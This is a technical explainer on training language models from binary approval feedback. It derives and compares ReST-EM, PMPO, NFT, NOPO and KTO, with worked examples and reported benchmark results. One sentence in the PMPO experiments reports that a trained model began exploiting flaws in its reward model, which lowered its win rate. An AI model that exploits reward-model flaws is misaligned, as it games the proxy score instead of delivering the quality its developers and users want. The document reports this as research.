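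$$\log P_\theta(O=1 \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,P(O=1 \mid x,y)}{q(y \mid x)}\right] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, O=1)\big).$$

The KL term is never negative, so the first term is a lower bound on the objective. The method alternates between two steps.

The E-step keeps the model fixed at the reference and sets $q$ to the conditioned policy, which makes the KL term zero. Under this policy, each answer's probability is its reference probability times its approval probability, divided by the approval rate at the prompt.

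The M-step keeps $q$ fixed and adjusts the model to raise the bound. Only $\log \pi_\theta$ depends on the model, so this means maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{P(O=1 \mid x,y)}{P(O=1 \mid x)}\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

This is weighted maximum likelihood. The model learns to imitate the reference model's answers, each weighted in proportion to its approval probability. If the model is flexible enough, it will equal $q$.

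After the E-step, the bound equals the objective at the reference model, so any model that raises the bound must also have a higher approval rate than the reference. In the running example with answers A, B and C, one round raises the approval rate from 62% to 78%. If the new model becomes the reference, a second round raises it to 83%. Further rounds bring it towards 90%, A's approval probability, as the model gives A more of its probability.

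### Training on approved answers only

The M-step requires $P(O=1 \mid x,y)$, which nobody knows exactly. If a scoring function is available, Abdolmaleki and colleagues make the probability proportional to an exponential of the score, as Levine did. If there are only labels, they set the probability to 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. Taken literally, this assumes that raters make no random errors and never disagree about an answer. Disapproved answers then have zero weight, and the M-step reduces to ordinary fine-tuning on the approved answers.

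This step works with a weaker assumption. Suppose the reference model writes 1,000 answers to the example prompt, and each gets one label. A appears 500 times and gets 450 thumbs-up, B appears 300 times and gets 150, and C appears 200 times and gets 20. Of the 620 approved answers, 73% are A, 24% are B and 3% are C, and these proportions are the conditioned policy. Noisy labels therefore lead to the right distribution on average, but training on them doesn't correct the raters' mistakes. If all 20 thumbs-up for C were slips, the model would still learn to answer C 3% of the time.

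Pooling approved answers across prompts also gives more weight to prompts with higher approval rates. A prompt where raters approve 90% of answers contributes nine times as many training examples as one where they approve 10%. The target at each prompt stays the same, but a network with limited capacity will fit the prompts with higher approval rates more closely.

An earlier method, ReST-EM, had already used a binary optimality variable in this way. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) call the variable O and make $P(O=1 \mid x,y)$ proportional to a non-negative reward. When the reward is 0 or 1, the method samples many solutions, fine-tunes the model on those that pass a check, and repeats. They tested it on competition mathematics (the MATH dataset, with 7,500 training problems) and introductory programming (APPS, with 2,342). The labels came from reference answers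 or test cases, which are less noisy than human ratings.

For each problem they sampled 32 solutions on MATH and 64 on APPS, but kept at most 10 correct ones so that easy problems would not dominate the training data. The larger of their PaLM 2 models gained about 6 percentage points in test accuracy on each dataset. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions also worked better than fine-tuning on human-written ones, even when both sets had one solution per problem.

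On MATH, a third round reached 41.9%, compared with 40.3% for a single round with three times as many solutions per problem. This is a little surprising, because one exact M-step would leave later rounds nothing to filter out. The extra gain presumably came from what finite samples had missed, such as correct solutions to problems the base model rarely solved. On APPS, the second round lowered test performance, and Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting to the small set of problems.

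Each further round of expectation–maximisation needs new answers and new labels, so a fixed log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down supports only one round. Where a program can check answers, new ones are easy to label. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, by Qin and Springenberg (2025), also treats fine-tuning on selected answers as reinforcement learning. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) summarises their argument that such fine-tuning optimises a lower bound on the reinforcement-learning objective, and that the bound loosens as the model moves away from the reference.

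### Disapproved answers by subtraction

Fine-tuning on approved answers discards 380 of the 1,000 labels in the example. To use them, Abdolmaleki and colleagues substitute $P(O=1 \mid x,y) = 1 - P(O=0 \mid x,y)$ into the M-step. After rescaling by a constant at each prompt and dropping terms that do not depend on the model, the objective becomes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x, O=0)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] \;-\; \frac{1}{P(O=0 \mid x)}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big).$$

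The first term lowers the probability of disapproved answers, and the second penalises the model for leaving the reference.

The penalty comes from counting the 620 approved answers as all 1,000 answers minus the 380 disapproved ones. Raising the total log-probability of the approved answers is therefore the same as raising it for all 1,000 and lowering it for the 380. Dividing the difference between these two totals by 380 gives 2.63 (1,000/380) times the average log-probability of all answers, minus the average for the disapproved ones. Raising the average log-probability of the reference model's answers is the same as reducing $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$. The penalty thus takes the place of the approved answers, which are among those the reference model produces.

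This KL divergence is the reverse of the one in the standard objective. It averages over the reference model's answers instead of the trained model's, so it becomes very large if the trained model stops giving an answer that the reference model gives regularly.

The exact weight on the penalty is one divided by the disapproval rate at that prompt. PMPO replaces it with a single constant, which the paper calls β. We write $\lambda$ instead, because β is already the coefficient on drift in the standard objective. With 380 disapproved answers, each answer's net weight is $380\lambda$ times its reference probability, minus the number of times raters disapproved of it.

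| Penalty weight λ | Net weight of A | Net weight of B | Net weight of C | Best policy (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 235 | 21 | −66 | None: objective unbounded |
| 2 | 330 | 78 | −28 | None: objective unbounded |
| 2.63 (exact) | 450 | 150 | 20 | 0.73, 0.24, 0.03 |
| 5 | 900 | 420 | 200 | 0.59, 0.28, 0.13 |
| 20 | 3,750 | 2,130 | 1,340 | 0.52, 0.30, 0.19 |

The exact weight recovers the conditioned policy. A larger weight gives a mixture of the conditioned policy and the reference model. At $\lambda = 1.5$, C has a negative net weight, so the objective grows without limit as C's probability approaches zero. In general, the objective has a maximum only if raters reject no answer more than $\lambda$ times as often as the average answer. They reject C 90% of the time and the average answer 38% of the time, so $\lambda$ must be at least 2.37.

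Losing C would do little harm in the example. But a neural network uses the same parameters to produce every answer, so an objective that keeps rewarding a lower probability for one answer keeps changing the others too. In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on grade-school mathematics problems with a reward of +1 for correct solutions and −1 for incorrect ones, using a fixed set of samples and no penalty for drift. Accuracy improved at first and then collapsed. By the end, most of the model's solutions no longer contained a readable final answer.

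### One constant for every prompt

Abdolmaleki and colleagues point out that the exact weight should be low where most of the reference model's answers are bad and high where few are. They use a constant for simplicity and advise setting it high enough to retain the preferred answers. In their ICLR 2025 poster, they note that learning from negative feedback alone requires a weight of at least 1. This minimum follows because a disapproval rate can't exceed 100%, but the example needs a weight above 2.

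If raters disapprove of only 5% of answers to a prompt, the exact weight is 20. With a constant of 2, the objective at that prompt is unbounded if raters reject any answer more than 10% of the time. If they disapprove of 95%, the exact weight is 1.05, and with a constant of 2 the best policy is 95% reference model and 5% conditioned policy. The same constant therefore pushes the model too hard where it already does well and barely changes it where it does badly. A large constant would prevent the first problem but worsen the second. A method could instead estimate the disapproval rate at each prompt, as PIPA does.

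Rescaling the objective at each prompt also changes each prompt's weight in training. The scaling factor is the approval rate divided by the disapproval rate, so it is 19 at a prompt with 95% approval and about 0.05 at one with 5%. A fully flexible model would reach the same solution with or without the rescaling, but a real model gives up accuracy on hard prompts to fit easy ones.

When both kinds of label are available, PMPO combines the two objectives:

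$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{approved}}\big[\log \pi_\theta\big] - (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{disapproved}}\big[\log \pi_\theta\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big).$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how much the approved answers count. The exact penalty weight is now $(1-\alpha)$ divided by the disapproval rate, so it is zero when training uses only approved answers.

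The objective averages the approved and disapproved answers separately, so filtering by label does no harm at any one prompt. Discarding half of the thumbs-up at random, for example, leaves both averages unchanged in expectation. But $\lambda$ should reflect the disapproval rate before filtering, which can't be measured from the filtered data. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) uses PMPO to train an agent inside a learned simulation. The method sorts the agent's experience by whether the outcome was better or worse than expected, ignores by how much, and relies on the separate averages to balance the two groups.

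### What the experiments tested

Abdolmaleki and colleagues compared training on approved answers only ($\lambda = 0$), disapproved answers only ($\lambda = 2$) and both ($\lambda = 0.5$). They used other values of $\lambda$ only when studying the penalty itself.

The simplest test used three standard functions for benchmarking optimisers. The policy proposed four points at each step, and the best two counted as approved and the worst two as disapproved. All three versions of PMPO optimised the functions, including the one trained only on the disapproved points.

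They used the same labelling for simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid stand, walk and run. A learned value function ranked four actions in each state. PMPO matched or outperformed its predecessor, MPO, and did well even when it learned only from disapproved actions. They varied $\lambda$ from 0 to 2. Learning from disapproved actions alone required $\lambda$ above 1, and without any penalty it could quickly collapse. Learning from approved actions alone worked at every $\lambda$. With both, the best results generally required $\lambda$ above 0.5. This agrees with the exact formula, which gives a weight of 1 when half the actions are disapproved and $\alpha$ is one half.

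In the language experiment, the researchers trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 500,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and a reward model fitted to human comparisons ranked them. Training on both the approved top half and the disapproved bottom half of each ranking was faster than training on either alone, and the results were competitive with DPO. GPT-4 judged the trained model's answers better than the original's. But partway through training, the version that used both halves began to exploit flaws in the reward model, and its win rate fell. Training on disapproved answers alone was again stable only with a large enough penalty.

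These experiments support the claim that subtraction works, but they hardly test the use of one constant for every prompt. Labelling the worst two of four answers as disapproved fixes the disapproval rate at 50% for every prompt, so the exact weight is always 2, the value used in the experiments for training on disapproved answers alone. The cut-off also moves with the model, because an answer counts as approved if it beats most of the other answers to the same prompt. A person's thumbs-up doesn't necessarily mean that, and disapproval rates in real logs vary from prompt to prompt. A penalty weight between 1 and 2 is too low in theory, yet it was apparently enough on some tasks, probably because these experiments regularly replaced the reference model with the current one, which limited how far any single objective could push the model.

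A robot-arm experiment comes closer to thumbs data, because each state had only one action, with one label. The task was to stack coloured blocks using camera images, and the data were 140,000 episodes from an earlier training run. A value function marked the actions in the first 40,000 episodes as good or bad. Training the policy to imitate all the episodes served as the pull towards the reference.

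| Training signal | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitate all episodes | 24 |
| Approved actions and imitation | 26 |
| Approved actions only | 27 |
| Disapproved actions and imitation | 77 |
| Approved actions, disapproved actions and imitation | 93 |

Thumbs-down labels more than tripled the reward, while thumbs-up labels added little until the disapproved actions were also included. The first 40,000 episodes contained few good actions to copy but many bad ones to subtract from the full dataset. Abdolmaleki and colleagues say that they built the dataset to make this effect strong and that it may be weaker in more natural settings.

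None of these experiments used thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels from people, so they also don't show how PMPO performs when raters disagree.

### Learning from disapproval alone

At the exact weight, learning from disapproved answers has the same target as learning from approved ones. Its practical advantage depends on which kind of label is more plentiful or more reliable, and on how well one can estimate the KL divergence that keeps the model close to the reference. For language models, Abdolmaleki and colleagues compute this divergence using the full distribution over next tokens at each position, which is more precise than using only the sampled tokens. They list the need for a good estimate as a limitation of the method.

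Le Roux and colleagues object that a penalty of this kind stabilises training by partly or fully ignoring the negative examples. If the rewards are +1 and −1, adding 1 to each pulls the model towards the distribution that produced the data and makes training stable. But the rewards are then 2 and 0, which is the same as deleting the negative examples. The same result follows from PMPO's algebra when every answer has a label. Subtraction adds information only if the disapproved answers or the reference model's samples include something the approved set lacks, as in the robot-arm data.

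Their alternative multiplies the push against a bad answer by the ratio of the answer's current probability to its original probability, capped at 1. The push shrinks as the answer becomes rare, so the objective stays bounded without a penalty. On the grade-school problems, this worked substantially better than training on correct solutions alone. The best results came when correct solutions made up about 10–20% of the effective training weight.

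Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, keep the conditioned policy as the target and avoid the constant weight by measuring the approval rate. They sample several answers to each mathematics question and take the fraction that are correct as the approval rate, $r_x$. If $\pi_\theta$ is to be the conditioned policy, the distribution of incorrect answers must be $(\pi_{\text{ref}} - r_x \pi_\theta)/(1-r_x)$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model from the previous round. Fitting this expression to incorrect answers by maximum likelihood trains $\pi_\theta$ indirectly. They prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, incorrect answers alone recover the conditioned policy exactly. Here too, the push against a bad answer fades as that answer becomes rare. In their experiments, adding incorrect answers improved on fine-tuning with correct ones only, and the method matched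 or surpassed GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for such tasks. However, NFT needs several labels per prompt, and a log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback often has just one.

Some direct comparisons favour negatives even more strongly. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained two models on MATH problems using only correct answers, only incorrect answers or both, sampling new answers throughout. They measured how often at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeded. For a 7-billion-parameter model, training on incorrect answers alone improved the results over almost the whole range up to $k=256$. Training on correct answers alone improved them at $k=1$ but made them worse than before training once $k$ exceeded 8.

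Exact conditioning would not cause this loss of variety, because filtering out wrong answers leaves the relative probabilities of the correct ones unchanged. Zhu and colleagues trace the loss to the individual updates. Raising the probability of a sampled correct token lowers the probability of every other token, including other correct ones, and repeated updates concentrate the model on the solutions it happened to find early. Lowering the probability of a wrong token spreads that probability over the alternatives the model already favoured, which is closer to what conditioning does. The ReST-EM results suggest that the loss is avoidable. Singh and colleagues used only a few rounds, restarted from the base model each time, and found improvements at every number of attempts they tried.

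Disapproval is also useful when approval is unreliable. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) studies checks that can prove an answer wrong but not right, such as a short list of tests for a program. On one coding benchmark, every program that failed the public tests was wrong, but so were about 20% of those that passed. On another, about 65% of those that passed were wrong. In such cases, the chance of avoiding rejection, $1 - P(\text{rejected})$, can be much higher than the chance of being correct. The paper's method, NOPO, lowers the probability of rejected answers and never directly raises that of other answers. Averaged over five benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 46.9% of problems within 16 attempts before training, 52.9% after training with NOPO and 48.9% after training with GRPO. Neither this study nor that of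 Zhu and colleagues used human raters, whose thumbs-down may be no more reliable than their thumbs-up.

Xu and colleagues also point out that if a check rejects every sampled answer to a prompt, the rejections don't show where the probability should go instead. NOPO multiplies each update by the share of answers that passed, so such a prompt has no effect. It also has no effect under PMPO's exact objective, because at a disapproval rate of 100% the penalty weight is 1, the two terms cancel, and the objective is flat. With the constant weight of 2, the terms don't cancel, and the prompt pulls the model back towards a reference whose answers were all rejected.

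## KTO: which answers are pushed up

PMPO needs a penalty on drift because its push against a disapproved answer never weakens. KTO passes the log-ratio through a logistic curve instead, so each push fades once the model has moved far enough. Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced KTO in 2024. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts it to models that refine a whole text at once instead of writing it token by token. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) extends KTO to code and keeps its reference point and both weights.

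### The loss and its reference point

With $h_\theta$ for the log-ratio of the model in training, as before, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_O - v(x,y)\big], \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(h_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } O = 1,\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - h_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } O = 0. \end{cases}$$

The weight $\lambda_D$ applies to approved ("desirable") answers and $\lambda_U$ to disapproved ones. The leading $\lambda_O$ is whichever of the two matches the label, and it only keeps the loss from going negative. The reference point $z_0$ is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, the average log-ratio over the trained model's own answers. An approved answer therefore scores well only if training has raised its log-probability by more than that of the model's typical answer. Training updates $z_0$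 as the model changes but treats it as a fixed number when computing each gradient.

KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization) is motivated by prospect theory, in which people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point and feel losses more strongly, by a median factor of 2.25. KTO keeps little of this in practice. Its weights on gains and losses are both 1 by default, which removes the extra sensitivity to losses, and Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that a value function for money is "almost certainly different" from how people perceive the quality of text.

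Computing $z_0$ exactly would mean sampling new answers throughout training, which is slow. KTO instead reuses the answers in the current microbatch, the small group of examples that a processor handles at once. It pairs each of the $m$ prompts with the answer to the next prompt, averages the log-ratios, and replaces a negative average with zero:

$$\hat z_0 = \max\Big(0,\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i+1} \mid x_i)}\Big), \qquad y_{m+1} = y_1.$$

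All examples in the microbatch share this estimate. Ethayarajh and colleagues chose mismatched answers because matched ones are often deliberately good or bad, which makes their log-ratios unusually large. But a KL divergence averages over answers the model would actually give, and a mismatched pair may combine a tax question with a soup recipe. The average log-ratio of such answers can be negative even when the model has moved far from the reference model, and the estimate is then zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this bias, and they recommend setting $z_0$ to zero, to save computation, when the reference model has already been fine-tuned on the same approved answers.

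### The probability of the label, not its logarithm

KTO can be read as inference about the optimality variable if we assume that $P(O=1 \mid x,y) = \sigma(\beta(h_\theta - z_0))$. The log-odds of approval are then $\beta h_\theta$ plus an intercept of $-\beta z_0$. *PIPA* (Wang, Li and Liu, 2025) adopts this reading and treats $z_0$ as an assumption about the prior odds of disapproval.

KTO's intercept is hard to defend as an assumption about raters. The average of $\beta h_\theta$ over the trained model's own answers is $\beta z_0$, so the average log-odds of approval is zero. Raters would have to approve the model's typical answer about half the time, however good the model became. In the running example with $\beta = 1$, the odds-tilted policy gives answer A 93% of the time, and raters approve A 90% of the time. The policy's KL divergence from the reference is 0.47, so KTO's intercept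 would be −0.47, but the correct intercept is 1.57.

An error of two units would badly distort a maximum-likelihood fit, but KTO doesn't maximise likelihood. It maximises the average probability assigned to the labels, where maximum likelihood would maximise the average logarithm of that probability. Take one answer with approval probability $p$, set both weights to 1, and write $s = \sigma(\beta(h_\theta - z_0))$. KTO's expected value is

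$$p\,s + (1-p)(1-s) = (1-p) + (2p-1)\,s.$$

This is a straight line in $s$, so the best $s$ is 1 if $p$ is above one half and 0 if $p$ is below. The likelihood version, $p \log s + (1-p)\log(1-s)$, peaks at $s = p$. Maximum likelihood therefore moves $s$ toward 0.6 for an answer that raters approve 60% of the time and toward 0.9 for one they approve 90% of the time, whereas KTO pushes both answers up without a stopping point.

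*On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) proves this for symmetric losses, whose values for the two labels add up to a constant. KTO's loss is symmetric when the weights are equal. The best classifier under a symmetric loss shows only whether each probability exceeds one half, whereas the logistic loss, which is the likelihood version, recovers the log-odds.

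### The break-even probability

With general weights, the derivative of the expected value with respect to the answer's log-ratio is

$$\beta\,s(1-s)\,\big[\lambda_D\,p - \lambda_U\,(1-p)\big].$$

Everything outside the square brackets is positive, so the brackets determine the direction. KTO pushes an answer up exactly when

$$p > \frac{\lambda_U}{\lambda_D + \lambda_U}.$$

We call the right-hand side the break-even probability. It depends only on the weights, so a wrong $z_0$ cannot change whether an answer is pushed up or down.

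*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the same threshold for decisions where one kind of mistake is worse than the other. A bank may rationally refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because approving a fraudulent one would cost so much. In KTO, $\lambda_U$ is the penalty for raising an answer that a rater rejects, and $\lambda_D$ is the penalty for lowering one that a rater approves. Elkan recommends estimating probabilities from the data as they are and applying the threshold afterwards. KTO builds the threshold into training, so a developer who changes $\lambda_U$ or $\lambda_D$ has to retrain the model.

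The factor $s(1-s)$ is largest when the log-ratio equals the reference point $z_0$ and shrinks on either side. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $z_0 = 10$, the factor is 0.25 at a log-ratio of 10, 0.105 at 30 and 0.018 at −30. Since $z_0$ is never negative, the push weakens sooner for answers that training has made less likely than for those it has made more likely by the same amount.

The fading also affects approved answers that have become very unlikely under the model. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this useful because such an answer may be mislabeled. They also note that if the label is right, KTO may ignore a difficult example that the model needed. They suggest a smaller $\beta$ and more passes through the data to reduce this risk.

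An answer that is pushed up may not gain probability, because the probabilities of all the answers to a prompt sum to one. With equal weights, the break-even probability is 50%, so KTO pushes A up, pushes C down, and does not push B, which raters approve exactly half the time. B still loses probability at first, because the push on A is stronger than the push on C and part of A's gain comes from B.

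The eventual result has a simple form when $\beta$ is small and the labelled answers come from the reference model. The factor $s(1-s)$ is then nearly the same for every answer. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, which makes each surviving answer's probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\Big(p - \frac{\lambda_U}{\lambda_D+\lambda_U}\Big).$$

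Answers at or below break-even end up with none.

| $\lambda_D : \lambda_U$ | Break-even probability | Eventual policy (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.61 : 1 | 62% | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 : 1 | 50% | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 : 1 | 33% | 0.85, 0.15, 0 |
| 20 : 1 | 5% | 0.74, 0.24, 0.02 |
| 1 : 0 | 0% | 0.73, 0.24, 0.03 |

The last row is the conditioned policy. With no weight on disapproved answers and a small $\beta$, KTO becomes ordinary fine-tuning on approved answers. Consistent with this, when Ethayarajh and colleagues used KTO on approved answers only, the model averaged 29.6 over six benchmarks at $\beta = 0.01$, compared with 29.7 for ordinary fine-tuning. At $\beta = 0.1$, KTO averaged 31.1.

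When disapproved answers have any weight, KTO aims at a policy that gives no probability to answers below break-even and shares it all among the rest. This policy differs from both the conditioned policy and the odds-tilted one. Real training stops well before reaching it, and for answers of several hundred tokens the log-ratios can grow large enough for the fading to matter even at a small $\beta$. The table therefore shows the direction of training more than its outcome.

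### What balancing the labels does

Ethayarajh and colleagues advise choosing the weights according to the number of approved answers, $n_D$, and disapproved answers, $n_U$, so that

$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_D\,n_D}{\lambda_U\,n_U} \le \frac{3}{2}.$$

This range comes from experiments. Let $a$ be the approval rate in the dataset and $k$ the weighted ratio that the range bounds. The break-even probability is then $a/(a + k(1-a))$. This equals $a$ when $k = 1$ and falls as $k$ grows, so the rule keeps the break-even probability at or slightly below the dataset's approval rate.

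| Approval rate in the dataset | Break-even, equal weights | Break-even, $k = 1$ | Break-even, $k = 4/3$ | Break-even, $k = 3/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 10% | 8% | 7% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 43% | 40% |
| 62% | 50% | 62% | 55% | 52% |
| 90% | 50% | 90% | 87% | 86% |

In the running example, exact balancing ($k = 1$) raises the break-even probability from 50% to 62%, so B, which was neutral, is pushed down. B stays below break-even throughout the recommended range. This is sensible because 62% is also the approval probability above which an answer becomes more likely under the conditioned policy.

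As of 2026, Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the documentation for KTO in the company's TRL training library, gives nearly the same advice. It recommends raising the weight on the rarer label until the weighted ratio is between 1:1 and 4:3, but both weights still default to 1. On a log with 90% thumbs-up, these defaults push up any answer that more than half of raters approve, including many that are worse than what the model usually writes. They also push down answers that 40% of raters approve on a log with 10% thumbs-up, even though that is four times the average. Ethayarajh and colleagues make an exception for tasks where bad answers do the most harm, such as preventing toxic output. For these they suggest a weighted ratio below 1, which puts the break-even probability above the approval rate.

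Exact balancing also undoes filtering by label. Suppose again that users who dislike an answer are three times as likely to press a button. The approval rate in the dataset then falls from 62% to 35%. With equal weights, an answer needs 50% approval in the dataset to be pushed up, which corresponds to 75% among all users. Exact balancing moves the break-even probability to 35% in the dataset, which still corresponds to 62% among all users. If random slips by raters are equally common for every answer, they don't change whether an answer is pushed up or down either, because they shrink the gap between its approval probability and the average without reversing it. Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove more generally that, under a symmetric loss, balanced training on corrupted labels has the same solution as balanced training on clean labels, even when the error rates are unknown.

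Menon, Narasimhan and colleagues (2013) show in *On the Statistical Consistency of Algorithms for Binary Classification under Class Imbalance* that, in ordinary classification and under mild conditions, balanced training approaches the best possible average of two rates, the share of positives classified correctly and the share of negatives classified correctly. For thumbs data, both rates and the break-even probability are calculated over all prompts together.

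Pooling prompts that differ in difficulty causes trouble. Suppose the overall approval rate is 62%, and raters approve two answers to a hard question 40% and 10% of the time and two answers to an easy one 95% and 80% of the time. After exact balancing, KTO pushes down both answers to the hard question and pushes up both answers to the easy one. Conditioning on approval would raise the better answer to each question. If the labels cover all the likely answers to a prompt, the requirement that probabilities sum to one corrects much of this early in training, since KTO pushes the 40% answer down less than the 10% answer. With one label per prompt, there is no such correction, and the probability taken from a decent answer to a hard question goes to answers that nobody has judged.

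### Splitting pairs into labels

Most public feedback datasets contain paired comparisons. To use them, Ethayarajh and colleagues label the preferred answer in each pair as desirable and the other as undesirable. They call this assumption naive and expect a more careful conversion to work better. The TRL library makes the same split automatically when a developer supplies pairs.

After the split, every prompt has one thumbs-up for each thumbs-down, so its approval rate is one half. A label now records only whether the rater preferred that answer to the other one in its pair, so a bad answer can get a thumbs-up and an excellent one a thumbs-down.

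In the running example, suppose that the reference model writes both answers in each pair and that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, choosing at random when the two answers are the same. A then wins 72% of its comparisons, B 38% and C 14%. These win rates replace the approval probabilities. B was neutral under equal weights when raters judged it alone, but it is now well below break-even.

The win rates rank the answers correctly but understate the differences between them. A and B differ by 2.20 in log-odds of approval but only by 1.42 in log-odds of winning against a random opponent. This matters little for a method that needs only the order. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, 2024) argues for such methods and proposes training reward models with ordinary binary classifiers, which preserve the order without the Bradley–Terry form.

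Splitting also makes KTO's task easier than it would be with real thumbs data. Equal weights are already balanced at every prompt, so a single break-even probability suits all prompts. The conversion removes the information that caused the difficulty with hard and easy questions, so experiments on split pairs can't show how well KTO works when approval rates vary from prompt to prompt.

### Two theorems about preferences and values

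Ethayarajh and colleagues offer two theoretical reasons why KTO might do better than DPO on the same data.

By the theorem mentioned earlier, adding the same constant to every reward at a prompt changes the values $\sigma(\beta(r - z_0))$ if $z_0$ stays fixed, but doesn't change the preferences. For example, suppose $\beta = 1$, $z_0 = 0$ and two answers have rewards of 1 and −1. Their values are 0.73 and 0.27, and a rater prefers the first 88% of the time. Adding 3 to both rewards raises the values to 0.98 and 0.88, while the preference remains 88%.

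The theorem is correct, but it doesn't establish that KTO learns these values. If the reference point were the average reward, adding a constant to every reward would raise the reference point by the same amount and leave the values unchanged. KTO's own reward, the log-ratio, can't shift by a constant at a prompt, because the model's probabilities must still sum to one. After splitting, the labels also contain no more information than the pairs did. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that the theorem may help explain why people favoured KTO over DPO by a wider margin than GPT-4 did. In 214 comparisons per method against answers from the OpenAssistant dataset, human judges preferred the KTO model's answers 72.9% of the time and the DPO model's 62.1%. GPT-4's figures in a similar test were 65.2% and 60.0%. These results are encouraging for KTO but have many possible explanations.

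The other theorem deals with raters who contradict each other. Suppose there are only two answers to a prompt, and a share $q$ of raters, more than half, prefers $y_a$ to $y_b$. The optimal DPO policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(y_a \mid x)}{\pi(y_b \mid x)} = \Big(\frac{q}{1-q}\Big)^{1/\beta}\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_b \mid x)}.$$

If $y_b$ is sufficiently more likely than $y_a$ under the reference model, the DPO policy still produces $y_b$ more often, even though the majority prefers $y_a$. With a 60% majority and $\beta = 0.1$, $y_b$ would have to be more than 58 times as likely as $y_a$ under the reference model. With a 51% majority, 1.5 times as likely is enough. But a KTO update with equal weights always raises the probability of $y_a$ relative to that of $y_b$.

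This follows from the break-even rule. After splitting, $y_a$ has an approval probability of $q$ and $y_b$ of $1-q$, which lie on opposite sides of one half. But the theorem compares DPO's final policy with the direction of a single KTO step. DPO also raises $y_a$ relative to the reference model, but only until the gain no longer justifies the drift, as the penalised objective requires. If KTO training continued indefinitely on these two answers, it would give $y_a$ all the probability, even with a 51% majority. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge in their impact statement that siding with the majority like this conflicts with many theories of fairness.

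### The evidence from 2024

The main ablations start from a 7-billion-parameter model, Zephyr-β-SFT, and train it for one pass over UltraFeedback, a dataset of synthetic comparisons. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, standard KTO scored 53.5 and DPO scored 40.0. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, KTO scored 52.6 and DPO scored 44.1.

Removing $z_0$ lowered scores on both tests by about four points. The drop more likely reflects how the pushes fade than an effect of the intercept, as suggested earlier, because $z_0$ doesn't move the break-even probability. The average over six benchmarks fell less, from 39.9 to 38.1. Removing the logistic curve, so that no push fades, was far more harmful. The score on BIG-Bench Hard fell to 6.1, much like the collapse that Le Roux and colleagues saw when they trained on fixed rewards of +1 and −1.

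Ethayarajh and colleagues also varied $\lambda_D$ while keeping $\lambda_U$ at 1.

| $\lambda_D$ | Break-even probability | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 67% | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| 0.75 | 57% | 52.0 | 50.6 |
| 1.00 | 50% | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| 1.33 | 43% | 52.0 | 45.4 |
| 2.00 | 33% | 43.0 | 45.3 |

Both scores peak where the break-even probability equals the dataset's approval rate of 50%. But the best setting varies across tests and datasets. The score on a programming test was lowest or second-lowest at $\lambda_D = 1$, and a weighted ratio of 4:3 worked best on a mixture of three other datasets.

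To check whether KTO depends on having both halves of each pair, the researchers discarded up to 90% of the desirable answers before training Llama-7B. The model still outperformed one trained with DPO on the complete pairs. In the most extreme case, with ten undesirable answers for each desirable one, they set $\lambda_D = 13.33$. The break-even probability was then 7% in the remaining data, which corresponds to 43% in the original data, the same as if they had kept all the data and set $\lambda_D$ to 1.33. The experiment therefore reduced the amount of data without changing which answers KTO pushed up. With equal weights, an answer would have needed a 91% approval probability in the original data to gain from training, so KTO's tolerance of imbalance depends on adjusting the weights.

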